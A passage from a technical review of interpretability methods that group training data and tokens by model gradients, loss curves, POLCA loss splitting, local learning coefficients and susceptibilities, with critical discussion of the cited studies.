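| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Steering worked best by far for bulleted lists. The rate of bullet use rose steadily with the strength of the change and reached 94%, so the model must have been using bullets for most of the questions that did not call for them. The bulleted-list atom has one of the two lowest coherence scores in the table, so coherence is a poor predictor of how well an atom steers.

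The other increases, of 1 and 5 percentage points, are less convincing and could easily be chance. With 100 questions, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest rate is the best of ten attempts. Rosser suggests that numbered lists had little room to increase, but that could also be true of bulleted lists if only the questions that invite lists were counted.

Reductions in a behavior are harder to interpret, because damaging a model can also stop it from doing something. When steered strongly away from yes/no answers, the model stopped making sense. Rosser doesn't report a test with random directions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the suppression is damage. The atom for missing input, which Rosser labels "refusal", may also represent something broader. Steered one way, the model replied "Okay." to incomplete requests instead of asking for the missing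 text, and steered the other way, it became wordier.

A successful test isn't enough to show that an atom is one of the model's own units. Moving the weights against a document's gradient makes its response more likely, so an atom that comes from documents with bulleted lists should produce more bullets whether or not the model has a separate mechanism for them. A fairer test would compare the atom with the average gradient of documents hand-picked for containing bullets. If the atom steered more cleanly than that average, it would be better evidence that the method had found one of the model's own units.

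### Training an expert for each cluster

Two other groups cluster document gradients for a practical purpose. When different kinds of documents have opposing gradients, training on them together can make a model worse at each kind. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by giving each cluster its own LoRA adapter, called an expert.

They first train one adapter on 5% of the data. This warm-up makes sense because *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found that gradient directions can change substantially early in fine-tuning but soon settle. They then use a small set of gradients to choose the number of clusters and their starting centres, and assign each document to the centre with the highest cosine similarity to its gradient. Finally, they train an expert on each cluster and train a small separate network, the router,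 to choose an expert based on the text of a new request.

In one test, Sridharan and colleagues combined 3,000 documents from each of four sources: finance, children's stories, code and mathematics. The method found seven clusters. Judging by their most distinctive words, four correspond closely to the four sources. One of these has "stock" and "tax", for example, and another has "Lily" and "mom". The other three are more mixed. One combines "function" and "return" with "price", and another combines "prime" and "matrix" with "loop". The researchers take the mixed clusters as evidence that gradients group documents by what the model learns from them, regardless of source.

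The experts did perform well on the mixed data, where LLaMA-2-7B reached 59.1% accuracy with gradient clusters, 53.3% with clusters based on text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text), and 48.1% with a single adapter. Gradient clusters also beat text clusters on two mathematics benchmarks and with a smaller model, by between 1.6 and 13.9 points across the six comparisons. On the mixed data, however, the gradient method used seven clusters and the text method five, so the gradients may not account for all of the gain there.

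Sridharan and colleagues' router, which uses only text, chose the right expert 99.4% of the time. Comparing a request's embedding with the average embedding of each cluster was right 95.1% of the time. These results complicate their claim that text similarity is a poor guide to how a model learns, which they support with 500 pairs of sentences where similarity of meaning barely predicted similarity of gradients. Text may be a poor guide to how similar two documents' gradients are and still be enough to tell seven broad clusters apart. If so, the gradients helped to decide where to draw the boundaries, but the resulting groups are easy to recognise from the text.

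Better accuracy is also indirect evidence about the clusters, because several experts can outperform one for other reasons. *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) clustered the gradients of instructions alone and combined the predictions of all the experts. On a set of mathematics problems, Gemma-2b scored 20.41% with gradient clusters, 20.30% with random clusters of the same sizes and 18.61% with one adapter. With larger adapters, the scores were 27.33%, 26.87% and 26.39%. Most of the gain with the smaller adapters therefore came from having several experts. In the GradientSpace test, by contrast, random clusters did worse than a single adapter, probably because the system used only one expert per request and each had learned from a random fraction of the data.

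*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) extends the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks and use only a few of them at a time. Training the router with gradient information improved accuracy, but the experiments covered only fine-tuning for English text classification.

### Telling two teachers apart

*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) uses clusters to make a model's repeated attempts at a problem more varied. Suppose one approach solves a problem 20% of the time and another never does. A model that picks one approach at random and uses it for all ten attempts succeeds 45% of the time. Splitting the attempts evenly between the two approaches raises this to 67%. To control the split, the paper trains either one model that uses a particular approach on request or a separate model for each approach. Both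 methods require knowing which approach each training document uses.

They tested whether gradients could supply these labels for math solutions written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Clustering gradients from Qwen2.5 1.5B identified which model had written each solution with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 is high only when a cluster contains most of a group and little else. Rosser cites this result as confirmation that gradient clustering recovers functional groups.

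There were only two groups, each made up of solutions written by one model. Wu and colleagues describe the two models as having distinct problem-solving styles, and models often differ in layout and stock phrases as well. Both solved problems from the same collection, so the subject matter probably did not distinguish their solutions, but the wording could have. Wu and colleagues do not report trying to separate the solutions by text alone, so it is unknown how much the gradients added.

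Another dataset in the same paper would have been a more relevant test. In it, a model solves number puzzles by either depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it will go, or breadth-first search, which explores several lines side by side. The two groups of solutions differ in the procedure the model must carry out, although the procedure is also visible in the text. Wu and colleagues used the known labels for this dataset and did not report clustering its gradients.

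Applying gradient clustering to a large mathematics collection with no known groups improved the rate of solving problems over repeated attempts by up to 10%. The paper does not describe what the clusters contained. In the number puzzles, a random split of the training data sometimes helped, though less than the split by search method. The paper reports no random split for the mathematics collection.

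## Grouping tokens by how their loss falls

Gradients describe a model at one moment, but researchers can also use the model's history. If a model learns to carry digits in addition at around training step 2,000, its loss should fall at about that time on every token that depends on carrying. Researchers can therefore group tokens with similar loss curves. The losses can come from checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training, or from finished models of increasing size.

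### Curves with one drop and curves with several

In the parity data, each subtask's loss curve has a single drop. On real text, the loss on most tokens falls at several Pythia sizes, which Michaud and colleagues take as a sign that these tokens are polygenic, meaning that each benefits from several quanta. They reason that if a larger model has all the quanta of a smaller one plus some new ones, a token whose loss falls at three sizes must benefit from at least three quanta. But the loss could also fall gradually because one skill improves by degrees, or because larger models solve the problem in a different way.

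Loss curves across model sizes also have very few points, while a training run can supply hundreds. With seven models, a single drop can fall in only six places, so many unrelated skills would have to drop between the same two sizes.

### Abrupt drops and random seeds

To test whether the abrupt drops were only noise, Michaud and colleagues suggested training several models of each size with different random seeds, which set the initial weights, and checking whether the average loss across seeds falls smoothly.

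*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. In one task, the model had to repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. But the jump came at very different steps in different runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs succeeded at each of the 160 and 410 million sizes, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. Results for indirect object identification were similar.

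The jumps seem to reflect a real change inside the model. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after a jump into the checkpoint before it.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that performance on some tasks is bimodal across seeds, with runs tending to cluster around a good result and a bad one. Scale changes how likely the good result is. This weakens the test that Michaud and colleagues proposed, because a smooth fall in average loss cannot rule out discrete skills. Suppose a token's loss is 3 nats before a model learns some skill and 0.5 afterwards, and that 20%, 50% and 90% of runs learn the skill at three successive model sizes. The average loss then falls smoothly from 2.5 to 1.75 to 0.75, even though no single run has a loss near 1.75. Researchers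 therefore need to look at the individual runs.

Random variation in when a run learns a skill is less of a problem for clustering, because two tokens that depend on the same skill should both improve in whichever run learns it. The variation might even help, since two unrelated skills that appear together in one run will often appear at different times in another, and clustering curves from several runs at once should separate them. The *Skill-it!* experiments on LEGO combined results from ten models, though their purpose was to vary the training mixture.

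Timing may also be more regular than the Pythia results suggest. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through three training runs with different seeds and found that the same token's loss fell at about the same time in each, though they show only representative tokens. Their models may have been more consistent because they were bigger, since the larger Pythia models were also more consistent than the smaller ones. The Pythia tests also used examples that depend on particular attention patterns, which may be unusually sensitive to the choice of seed.

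The same paper gives the best evidence so far that a smooth average on real text can hide localised drops. In the main experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss of each token in a validation set, using four adjustable numbers: the loss before the drop, the loss after it, the time of the drop and its sharpness. They then sorted the tokens into 40 groups by the time of the drop and found that the drops had similar shapes in every group. Placing copies of one average shape at the measured times closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell.

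Fitting a curve with one drop doesn't settle whether tokens are monogenic, because the curve can only capture a token's largest improvement, and with low sharpness it can also fit a gradual decline. Wang, Yang and colleagues say they use the curve as a simple way to extract the dominant event from noisy data.

### How a sum hides separate drops

Suppose a token depends on two skills, each of which lowers its loss by 1 nat. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), called a sigmoid, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is steepest at z = 0. If the model learns one skill around step 2,000 and the other around step 3,000, the token's loss at step t might be

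ℓ(t) = 2 − σ((t − 2000)/500) − σ((t − 3000)/500).

| Step | Reduction from the earlier skill | Reduction from the later skill | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.86 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.38 |
| 2,500 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

The remaining loss has only one drop, which is steepest at step 2,500, although the model learns neither skill fastest at that step. Two drops of this width give the summed loss two separate steep stretches only if their centres are more than about 1,320 steps apart. With more skills, the curve is even smoother.

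Clustering on these curves would put a token that needs only the earlier skill and a token that needs only the later one into different clusters. The token that needs both has a third kind of curve, so it would end up in a separate cluster or among the outliers, even though it shares a skill with each of the others.

The opposite error, merging unrelated skills that the model learns at the same time, is probably common. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* describes models that first learn short word sequences, then use longer context to gradually refine their less probable predictions. The loss on many tokens may therefore fall together early in training simply because the previous word or two is enough to predict them.

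### How POLCA splits the loss

Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) is meant to solve both problems by splitting each token's loss change according to the direction in which the weights moved. If two unrelated skills involve movement in different directions, their tokens can have different loss curves along those directions even when their overall losses fall together. A token that needs two skills can have a separate drop in loss for each. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2024) tested the method on synthetic arithmetic in *Loss in the Crowd* and added English text in their later paper, *Hidden Breakthroughs*.

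Kangaslahti and colleagues first choose the directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. At each of a series of checkpoints, the researchers compute the leading eigenvector after excluding the directions they already have, so all the directions are at right angles to each other. The full Hessian for their addition model would have about 90 trillion entries, but they can find its eigenvectors without writing it out, by multiplying it by a series of vectors. They expect these directions to be interpretable because samples' gradients vary strongly along them, which could mark a boundary between different kinds of sample.

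The next step is to calculate how much each direction contributed to a token's loss change between two checkpoints. Let b be a direction of length 1 and d the distance that the weights moved along it. Let s<sub>x</sub> be the slope of the loss on token x in that direction, which is the dot product of b with the token's gradient, and let λ<sub>x</sub> be the curvature of the loss in that direction. The contribution is approximately

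s<sub>x</sub>d + ½λ<sub>x</sub>d².

The first-order term, s<sub>x</sub>d, is the slope times the distance. With a slope of −3 and a distance of 0.1, it gives a loss change of −0.3. The second-order term corrects for the change in slope over that distance. If the curvature is 20, this adds ½ × 20 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the contribution becomes −0.2.

Computing the curvature separately for every token would take too much compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore estimate it by multiplying the curvature of the average loss by the ratio of the change in the token's slope between the two checkpoints to the change in the average slope. They reason that a token with higher curvature has a slope that changes faster. The estimate assumes that the directions are also eigenvectors of each token's own Hessian, which they admit is unlikely.

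They checked the estimate on 400 tokens and found a typical error of 0.145. They consider this small but do not give the typical size of the quantity being estimated. They describe the curves with and without the second-order term as very similar, but they report a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987, which would mean the curves are very different unless the two values were swapped.

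A token's *projected loss* is the sum of its contributions along b from the start of training. It starts at zero and falls whenever movement along b makes the token easier to predict.

Training can bounce back and forth along some of the most sharply curved directions without making lasting progress, so Kangaslahti and colleagues keep only the directions along which the average projected loss falls over training. For each of these directions, they also remove the tokens whose own projected loss rises. In the addition experiment, this removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens per direction, so each clustering covers only about half of the data. A token removed for one direction can still be included for another.

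Finally, they run HDBSCAN on the projected-loss curves, separately for each direction, and discard the outliers. They define a hidden breakthrough as a sudden change in a cluster's projected loss that does not appear in the exact loss, meaning the ordinary loss before any splitting. In the addition experiment, they counted hidden breakthroughs by looking for sudden changes after step 1,000, by which time the average exact loss had levelled off.

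Tokens whose losses drop together along one direction may not share a skill. At each step, the distance d along a given direction is the same for every token. If the weights barely move along b until step 2,000 and then move quickly, the loss of every remaining token with a steady slope will drop at step 2,000, whatever skills the token needs. The clusters must then come from differences in the size of the slopes and how they change over training. Projected-loss curves are therefore closer to a record of gradients over time than to ordinary loss curves.

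A hidden breakthrough may also leave the model no better at predicting the token overall. If a token's exact loss stays flat while its projected loss drops along one direction, either movement in other directions is raising its loss by about the same amount or the approximation is wrong. The model may have learned something useful for the token while losing something else.

### Finding carries in three-digit addition

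Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer model with about 9 million weights that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They used 1,250 problems with four output digits each, or 5,000 output tokens, and computed 50 directions over 10,000 training steps. Each output digit has two known labels, its place and whether it receives a carry. For example, in 457 + 268 = 0725, only the 2 and the 7 receive carries.

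Clustering by exact loss produced only two clusters. They separated the digit places fairly well, because the model learns the places at different times, but they did not separate carries. The researchers measured carry separation by homogeneity, here the share of a cluster's tokens that receive a carry. They counted only clusters whose carries were mostly in the tens and hundreds places, since a carry into the thousands place means only that the first digit is 1. The best homogeneity for exact loss was 0.514. With random digits, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry, so 0.514 is barely better than the result of putting all the tens and hundreds digits together.

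The table compares this with several ways of splitting the loss. Loss change allocation, an older method, assigns loss changes to individual weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues applied it to the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training. Fisher information here means the square of a token's slope along each POLCA direction. Recall is the share of carry tokens that the best cluster contains, excluding tokens that HDBSCAN treated as outliers.

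| What the researchers clustered | Best carry homogeneity | Recall of that cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Loss change allocation | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| Fisher information | 0.664 | 0.947 | 28.4% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
| POLCA, first-order term only | 0.948 | 0.767 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

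POLCA's best cluster contains most of the carries and almost nothing else, so it captures a skill that the exact loss curves did not reveal. However, each homogeneity score is for the best cluster only, which favours methods that produce more clusters.

Random directions also did well, with a homogeneity of 0.902, so most of the improvement over exact loss comes from splitting the loss by direction, and less from using the Hessian. This is possibly because samples with similar gradients have similar slopes along almost any direction, so even a random direction gives a rough comparison of their gradients. Loss change allocation may have scored lower because it used only 50 individual weights, a tiny part of the model, whereas a random direction involves every weight.

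The Hessian matters much more for the hidden breakthroughs, which appeared in 35.5% of clusters for POLCA but only 3.1% for random directions. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints used to build the directions only lowered the share to 30.4%, so the order hardly matters. Fisher information doesn't depend on how far the weights moved, yet it also produced breakthroughs in 28.4% of clusters, so sudden movement along a direction is unlikely to explain all of them.

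The 0% for exact loss is a less useful comparison because there were only two clusters, and the test for breakthroughs covered the period after the average exact loss had levelled off. By then, clusters containing many of the tokens had little room for a sudden drop.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also used the known labels to tune the method. They chose the HDBSCAN settings, and picked Hessian eigenvectors over several other kinds of direction, because these worked best on the arithmetic data. The scores therefore show how well POLCA can recover carries after some tuning, which a researcher who did not know about carrying could not have done.

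### Clusters in Wikipedia text

English text has no correct grouping to compare the clusters with, so Kangaslahti and colleagues had to judge them by their contents. They trained a three-layer model with about 40 million weights on Wikipedia and followed its predictions on 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and removed 4 along which the average projected loss rose. They could give a simple label to at least one cluster in 22 of the remaining 26 directions.

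To label the clusters, the researchers used a program to tag the part of speech of the token to be predicted and of each of the three tokens before it. For each of these four positions, they found the smallest set of tags that covered at least 70% of the cluster, and they counted a label as simple if it needed no more than two tags. For instance, a cluster where most tokens follow a comma would be labeled "token after punctuation". The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the ten contexts closest to each cluster's most central member.

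The clusters include commas after parenthetical phrases, the word "of", foreign proper names, and repeated line breaks, which appear in at least three of the published directions. Clustering by exact loss again gave only two clusters, one of padding tokens that fill out short texts and one of continued nouns. POLCA finds more varied groups, but most are easy to describe by the predicted token or the one before it. Clustering the text itself might produce many of the same groups, and no one has published a baseline of this kind for the score of 22 out of 26.

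One direction offers better evidence of something beyond surface text. It separates appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun next to them, from similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. The projected losses of the two clusters roughly mirror each other, so changing the weights in a way that helps with one tends to hurt the other. This distinction would be subtle, since both kinds of phrase often follow a comma. But one of the three contexts printed for the appositive cluster ends with a radio station's change of name "on July", which contains no obvious appositive, so the label may not fit the whole cluster.

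The labelling method can also miss skills. A cluster of tokens that require the model to remember who is speaking might include many parts of speech and so fail to get a simple label. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the directions without simple labels to contain other interpretable clusters. Rare skills are even harder to find. Kangaslahti and colleagues set HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to 300 tokens, so a skill that matters for fewer than about 2.4% of the 12,600 tokens could not form a cluster by itself. For each direction, the method also set aside an average of 6,656 tokens because their projected loss rose.

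### The need for frequent checkpoints

POLCA needs frequent checkpoints because its approximation only works if the slope changes in a simple way between them. Kangaslahti and colleagues computed the contributions every 200 steps for the Wikipedia model. For the addition experiment, they did so every 20 steps according to their main text, but every 5 according to their list of settings. Even the Pythia models, which are unusually well documented, have public checkpoints only every 1,000 steps after step 1,000. Saving one every 20 steps would mean about 7,150 checkpoints over a full training run, compared with the 154 that exist.

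Wide gaps between checkpoints also make it harder to tell skills apart by timing. In the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the probability of the right token often jumped within one gap, so two skills learned 900 steps apart could appear to be learned at the same time. Exact-loss clustering has the same problem but needs only the losses, while POLCA also needs the gradients and the Hessian directions. Its authors say the computation needed to find those directions is the other main obstacle to using POLCA on larger models. They suggest that faster-to-compute directions might be enough, since random ones found carries almost as well, but random directions missed nearly all of the hidden breakthroughs the method was designed to find.

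## Measuring how parts of a model respond to data

Loss curves describe how a model reached its final weights. Researchers can also take a single checkpoint, disturb its weights at random and record how each prediction changes. If disturbing one attention head makes closing brackets much harder to predict but barely affects commas, the head probably matters more for brackets. Susceptibilities use this idea to give each sample a signature. They come from singular learning theory, a theory of models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes that neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular in this sense. The theory treats the shape of the loss around the trained weights as information about what the model has learned.

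### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss much. Let w* be the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε gets smaller, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the weights can change more freely.

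Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss rises as w². The loss stays below ε when w is between −ε<sup>1/2</sup> and ε<sup>1/2</sup>, an interval of length 2ε<sup>1/2</sup>, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the interval has length 2ε<sup>1/4</sup> and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0 to λ.

With two weights u and v and a loss of u² + v², the allowed region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives (u + v)² as a contrasting example. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so the allowed region is a long strip with a width proportional to √ε. λ is therefore 1/2, as if the model had only one weight. When the data determine all d weights of a model, λ is d/2.

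The coefficient λ also affects how probable a solution is in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. The negative logarithm of the probability of a region around w* is roughly nL + λ ln n, up to a constant, where n is the number of training samples and L is the loss at w*. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reviews this result. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ becomes more probable as n grows. *Patterning* (2026) therefore treats λ as a measure of a solution's complexity. Ordinary training does not sample weights according to these probabilities, so the result is only a guide to what real networks learn.

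### Estimating the coefficient with a random walk

The volume is impossible to compute directly for a real language model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimator that works on large networks. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that starts at w*. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. Over many steps, the walk visits weight settings with probability roughly proportional to

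exp{−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²}.

The number nβ sets how strongly the walk avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it stays near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*).

A single weight w with loss ½μw², where μ is the curvature, shows how the estimate depends on these settings. The true λ is 1/2 for any positive μ. With perfect sampling, the estimate is ½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ), a special case of a formula that Ji and colleagues give for any quadratic loss. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used in *Structural Inference*, the estimate is 0.495 for a curvature of 1,000, 0.25 for a curvature of 10 and 0.045 for a curvature of 1. In practice, the estimate therefore mainly counts directions whose curvature is high enough for the chosen settings.

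The walk can also move too far from the trained model. Ji and colleagues found that with standard settings on Pythia-1B, it moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the loss had almost no influence on the walk. Estimates from walks that go this far may describe a region where the model no longer behaves like the trained one.

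### Giving each attention head its own coefficient

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines the coefficient in two ways. The weight-refined version lets only some of the weights vary, such as those of one attention head. The data-refined version measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code. Researchers can combine the two to measure how tightly code constrains a particular head.

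They studied a language model with about 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP layers. They estimated each head's weight-refined coefficient throughout training and ran k-means on the resulting curves. The groups matched the types they had assigned by studying what the heads do. The types included induction heads, heads that attend to the previous token, and heads that attend to the current one. They called the remaining heads "multigram" heads, because disabling them mostly hurts the prediction of common token sequences, which may have gaps.

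The match is encouraging, but there are only 16 heads, and the multigram type is partly a leftover category. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to memorise more multigrams, and those with lower coefficients to follow simple rules such as repeating a sequence or matching a bracket. This is consistent with λ measuring complexity.

The model's two induction heads ended training with nearly the same coefficient on the full mixture of text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues then disabled each head and looked at the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters. This separate test supported the specialisation that the coefficient had suggested, although the researchers judged the difference by reading examples.

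They warn that the estimator assumes w* is a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. They trust the order of the heads' coefficients more than the values.

In a harder comparison on Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets, then measured the geometry of all 144 heads and MLP layers at 154 checkpoints. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in how much the model's bracket predictions depended on it (median partial rank correlation 0.51), but much of this was a trend shared across the model. The number of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual components but did not follow the growth of circuit components that had already formed. Geometry may therefore be more useful for detecting that something is changing than for identifying which component is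 responsible.

These results all compare parts of the model. A cluster of heads with similar curves does not show which tokens depend on the same skill. Grouping tokens requires a measurement for every combination of head and sample.

### Susceptibility: one number for each head and sample

Baker and colleagues obtain this measurement by asking how a head would respond if one sample counted for slightly more in the data. For a component C, such as an attention head, and a sample made up of a context x and the token y that follows it, the per-token susceptibility is

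χ<sub>xy</sub><sup>C</sup> = −Cov[φ<sub>C</sub>(w), ℓ<sub>xy</sub>(w) − L(w)].

Here w is a setting of the weights near the trained weights w*, ℓ<sub>xy</sub>(w) is the loss on the sample, and L(w) is the average loss over the data. The observable φ<sub>C</sub>(w) is the increase in average loss, L(w) − L(w*), when only the weights in C change. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

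A covariance can measure a response because the random walk samples each weight setting with a probability that depends on its loss. Giving the sample a small extra share h of the data changes the average loss from L to L + h(ℓ<sub>xy</sub> − L). This multiplies the probability of each weight setting by a factor proportional to exp{−nβh(ℓ<sub>xy</sub> − L)}, so settings that predict the sample badly become less likely. The average of φ<sub>C</sub> then changes with h at a rate of −nβ times its covariance with ℓ<sub>xy</sub> − L, and dividing this rate by nβ gives the susceptibility. Researchers can therefore estimate the response from the original model, without retraining it on changed data. Up to constants, the susceptibility is also the rate at which the head's refined learning coefficient changes as the data shift towards the sample.

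For example, suppose four random changes to one head raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 nats. The table shows what might happen to three samples.

| Token to be predicted | Change in its loss | Susceptibility (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | +0.05, +0.10, +0.15, +0.20 | −5 |
| Comma | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.25 |
| Repeated name | −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04 | +2.5 |

The bracket has a negative susceptibility because damaging the head worsens the prediction of the bracket more than the average prediction. Baker and colleagues call this *expression*, since the head seems to help predict the token. The repeated name has a positive susceptibility because the same damage makes the name more likely. They call this *suppression*, which could mean that the head raises the probability of a different continuation.

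A positive value is weaker evidence than this label suggests. The head has no effect on the comma, yet the comma's susceptibility is positive because its loss rises less than the average. Baker and colleagues subtract the mean over tokens before their analysis, but each sample is still measured relative to the others. A mildly positive value may therefore mean only that the head helps a token less than usual.

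A sample's signature is the list of its susceptibilities for all the heads. The list has 16 numbers in the 3-million-weight model, whereas a QDG signature for the smallest Pythia model has 19 million. Two samples are close when the same heads express and suppress them to similar degrees. Even the short list takes a lot of computation, because each head needs its own random walk. Computing the per-token values for four trained copies of this small model took 16 A100 GPUs about 50 hours each.

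Baker and colleagues checked whether susceptibilities repeat simpler measurements. They found that susceptibilities had almost no correlation with a token's ordinary loss, or with the change in its loss when they disabled the head. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities carry new information. It also means that a negative susceptibility does not reliably predict that removing the head will increase the token's loss. Making small changes to a head's weights tests something different from removing the head, so the two methods can identify different heads as important for a token.

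Susceptibilities depend on more than the token being predicted. In scientific papers, the token "to" had positive susceptibilities for one head when it was an ordinary word and negative ones when it was part of a LaTeX command, such as the one that prints an arrow. In posts from a technology forum, susceptibilities for another head separated slashes in web addresses from slashes in phrases like "either/or". However, the characters just before the token would often be enough to make these distinctions.

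### Modes and continuing "for similar reasons"

Gordon and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why susceptibilities should form meaningful groups, building on Chen and Murfet's analysis of patterns in text. The probabilities of each possible next token in each possible context can be arranged in a table, with a column for each context and a row for each token. A singular value decomposition splits this table into *modes*, each linking a pattern across contexts to a pattern across next tokens. A mode's singular value measures how much the mode contributes to the table.

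Chen and Murfet computed approximate modes from samples of the Pile. For two-token contexts, one mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another links openings such as "(ii" and "(v" to a closing bracket. Some modes resemble rules of grammar or punctuation, but they describe the text and do not depend on any model.

Gordon and colleagues use the example of a full stop, which may be followed by a capitalised word or a newline. Suppose three contexts are equally common, with the probabilities below. The last two columns give each context's loading on two modes, meaning how strongly it takes part in each.

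| Context ending in a full stop | Capitalised word | Newline | Uniform mode | Contrast mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a paragraph | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.22 |
| End of a list item | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1.22 |
| Unclear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The uniform mode represents what the contexts have in common, which is that either continuation is possible. Its singular value is 0.71, and its loading is 0.71 for both continuations. The contrast mode represents how the contexts differ. Its singular value is 0.46, and its loadings are 0.71 for the capitalised word and −0.71 for the newline. Each entry in the table is the sum, over the two modes, of the singular value times the two loadings. For a capitalised word in the middle of a paragraph, this gives 0.71 × 1 × 0.71 + 0.46 × 1.22 × 0.71 ≈ 0.9.

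A sample's *propensity* for a mode is its context's loading multiplied by its continuation's loading. For the contrast mode, this is 1.22 × 0.71 = 0.87 for a capitalised word mid-paragraph. It is also 0.87 for a newline after a list item, because both loadings are negative. Both samples follow the contrast strongly but in opposite directions. To tell them apart, the theory also uses mixed pairs, which combine the context pattern of one mode with the continuation pattern of another. Combining the uniform context pattern with the contrast continuation pattern gives 0.71 for the capitalised word and −0.71 for the newline.

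Gordon and colleagues show that a sample's susceptibilities are a weighted sum over all such pairs:

χ<sub>xy</sub> = Σ<sub>α,β</sub> s<sub>αβ</sub>(xy) χ<sub>αβ</sub> − χ̄.

The propensity s<sub>αβ</sub>(xy) depends only on the text. The vector χ<sub>αβ</sub> is the model's response to the context pattern of mode α combined with the continuation pattern of mode β, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero. If two tokens follow their contexts "for similar reasons", meaning their propensities are similar, the sums should also be similar. Samples that share a strong mode should therefore lie close together if the model responds strongly to that mode.

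The argument also assumes that the model responds weakly to all modes except the leading ones. Otherwise, two samples with similar propensities on the leading modes would not have close susceptibilities, because the propensity vectors of any two different samples are at right angles over the complete set of modes, however similar the texts seem. In the example, the decomposition has another context pattern with a singular value of zero. This pattern does not help predict the next token, but the unclear context still has a different loading on it from the other two contexts.

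Chen and Murfet give some support for this assumption. They prove that if a model's gradients are insensitive to the smaller modes, a random walk on the full data stays close to one on data without those modes. But they give only plausibility arguments for expecting this insensitivity in trained transformers.

Researchers cannot observe the modes of natural language directly, because that would require the true probability of every continuation in every context. They can compute approximate modes for short contexts, but a language model's context may be thousands of tokens long. The claim that one dominant mode causes a cluster of susceptibilities is therefore a hypothesis.

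A cluster can reflect a skill the model has acquired, but samples can also lie close together because the model has not learned to distinguish them. For example, if it has not learned to distinguish the middle of a paragraph from an unclear context, its response to the contrast mode's context pattern would be zero. A capitalised word would then have the same susceptibilities in both places, even though the text gives a much better reason for it in one of them.

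### Finding the induction circuit

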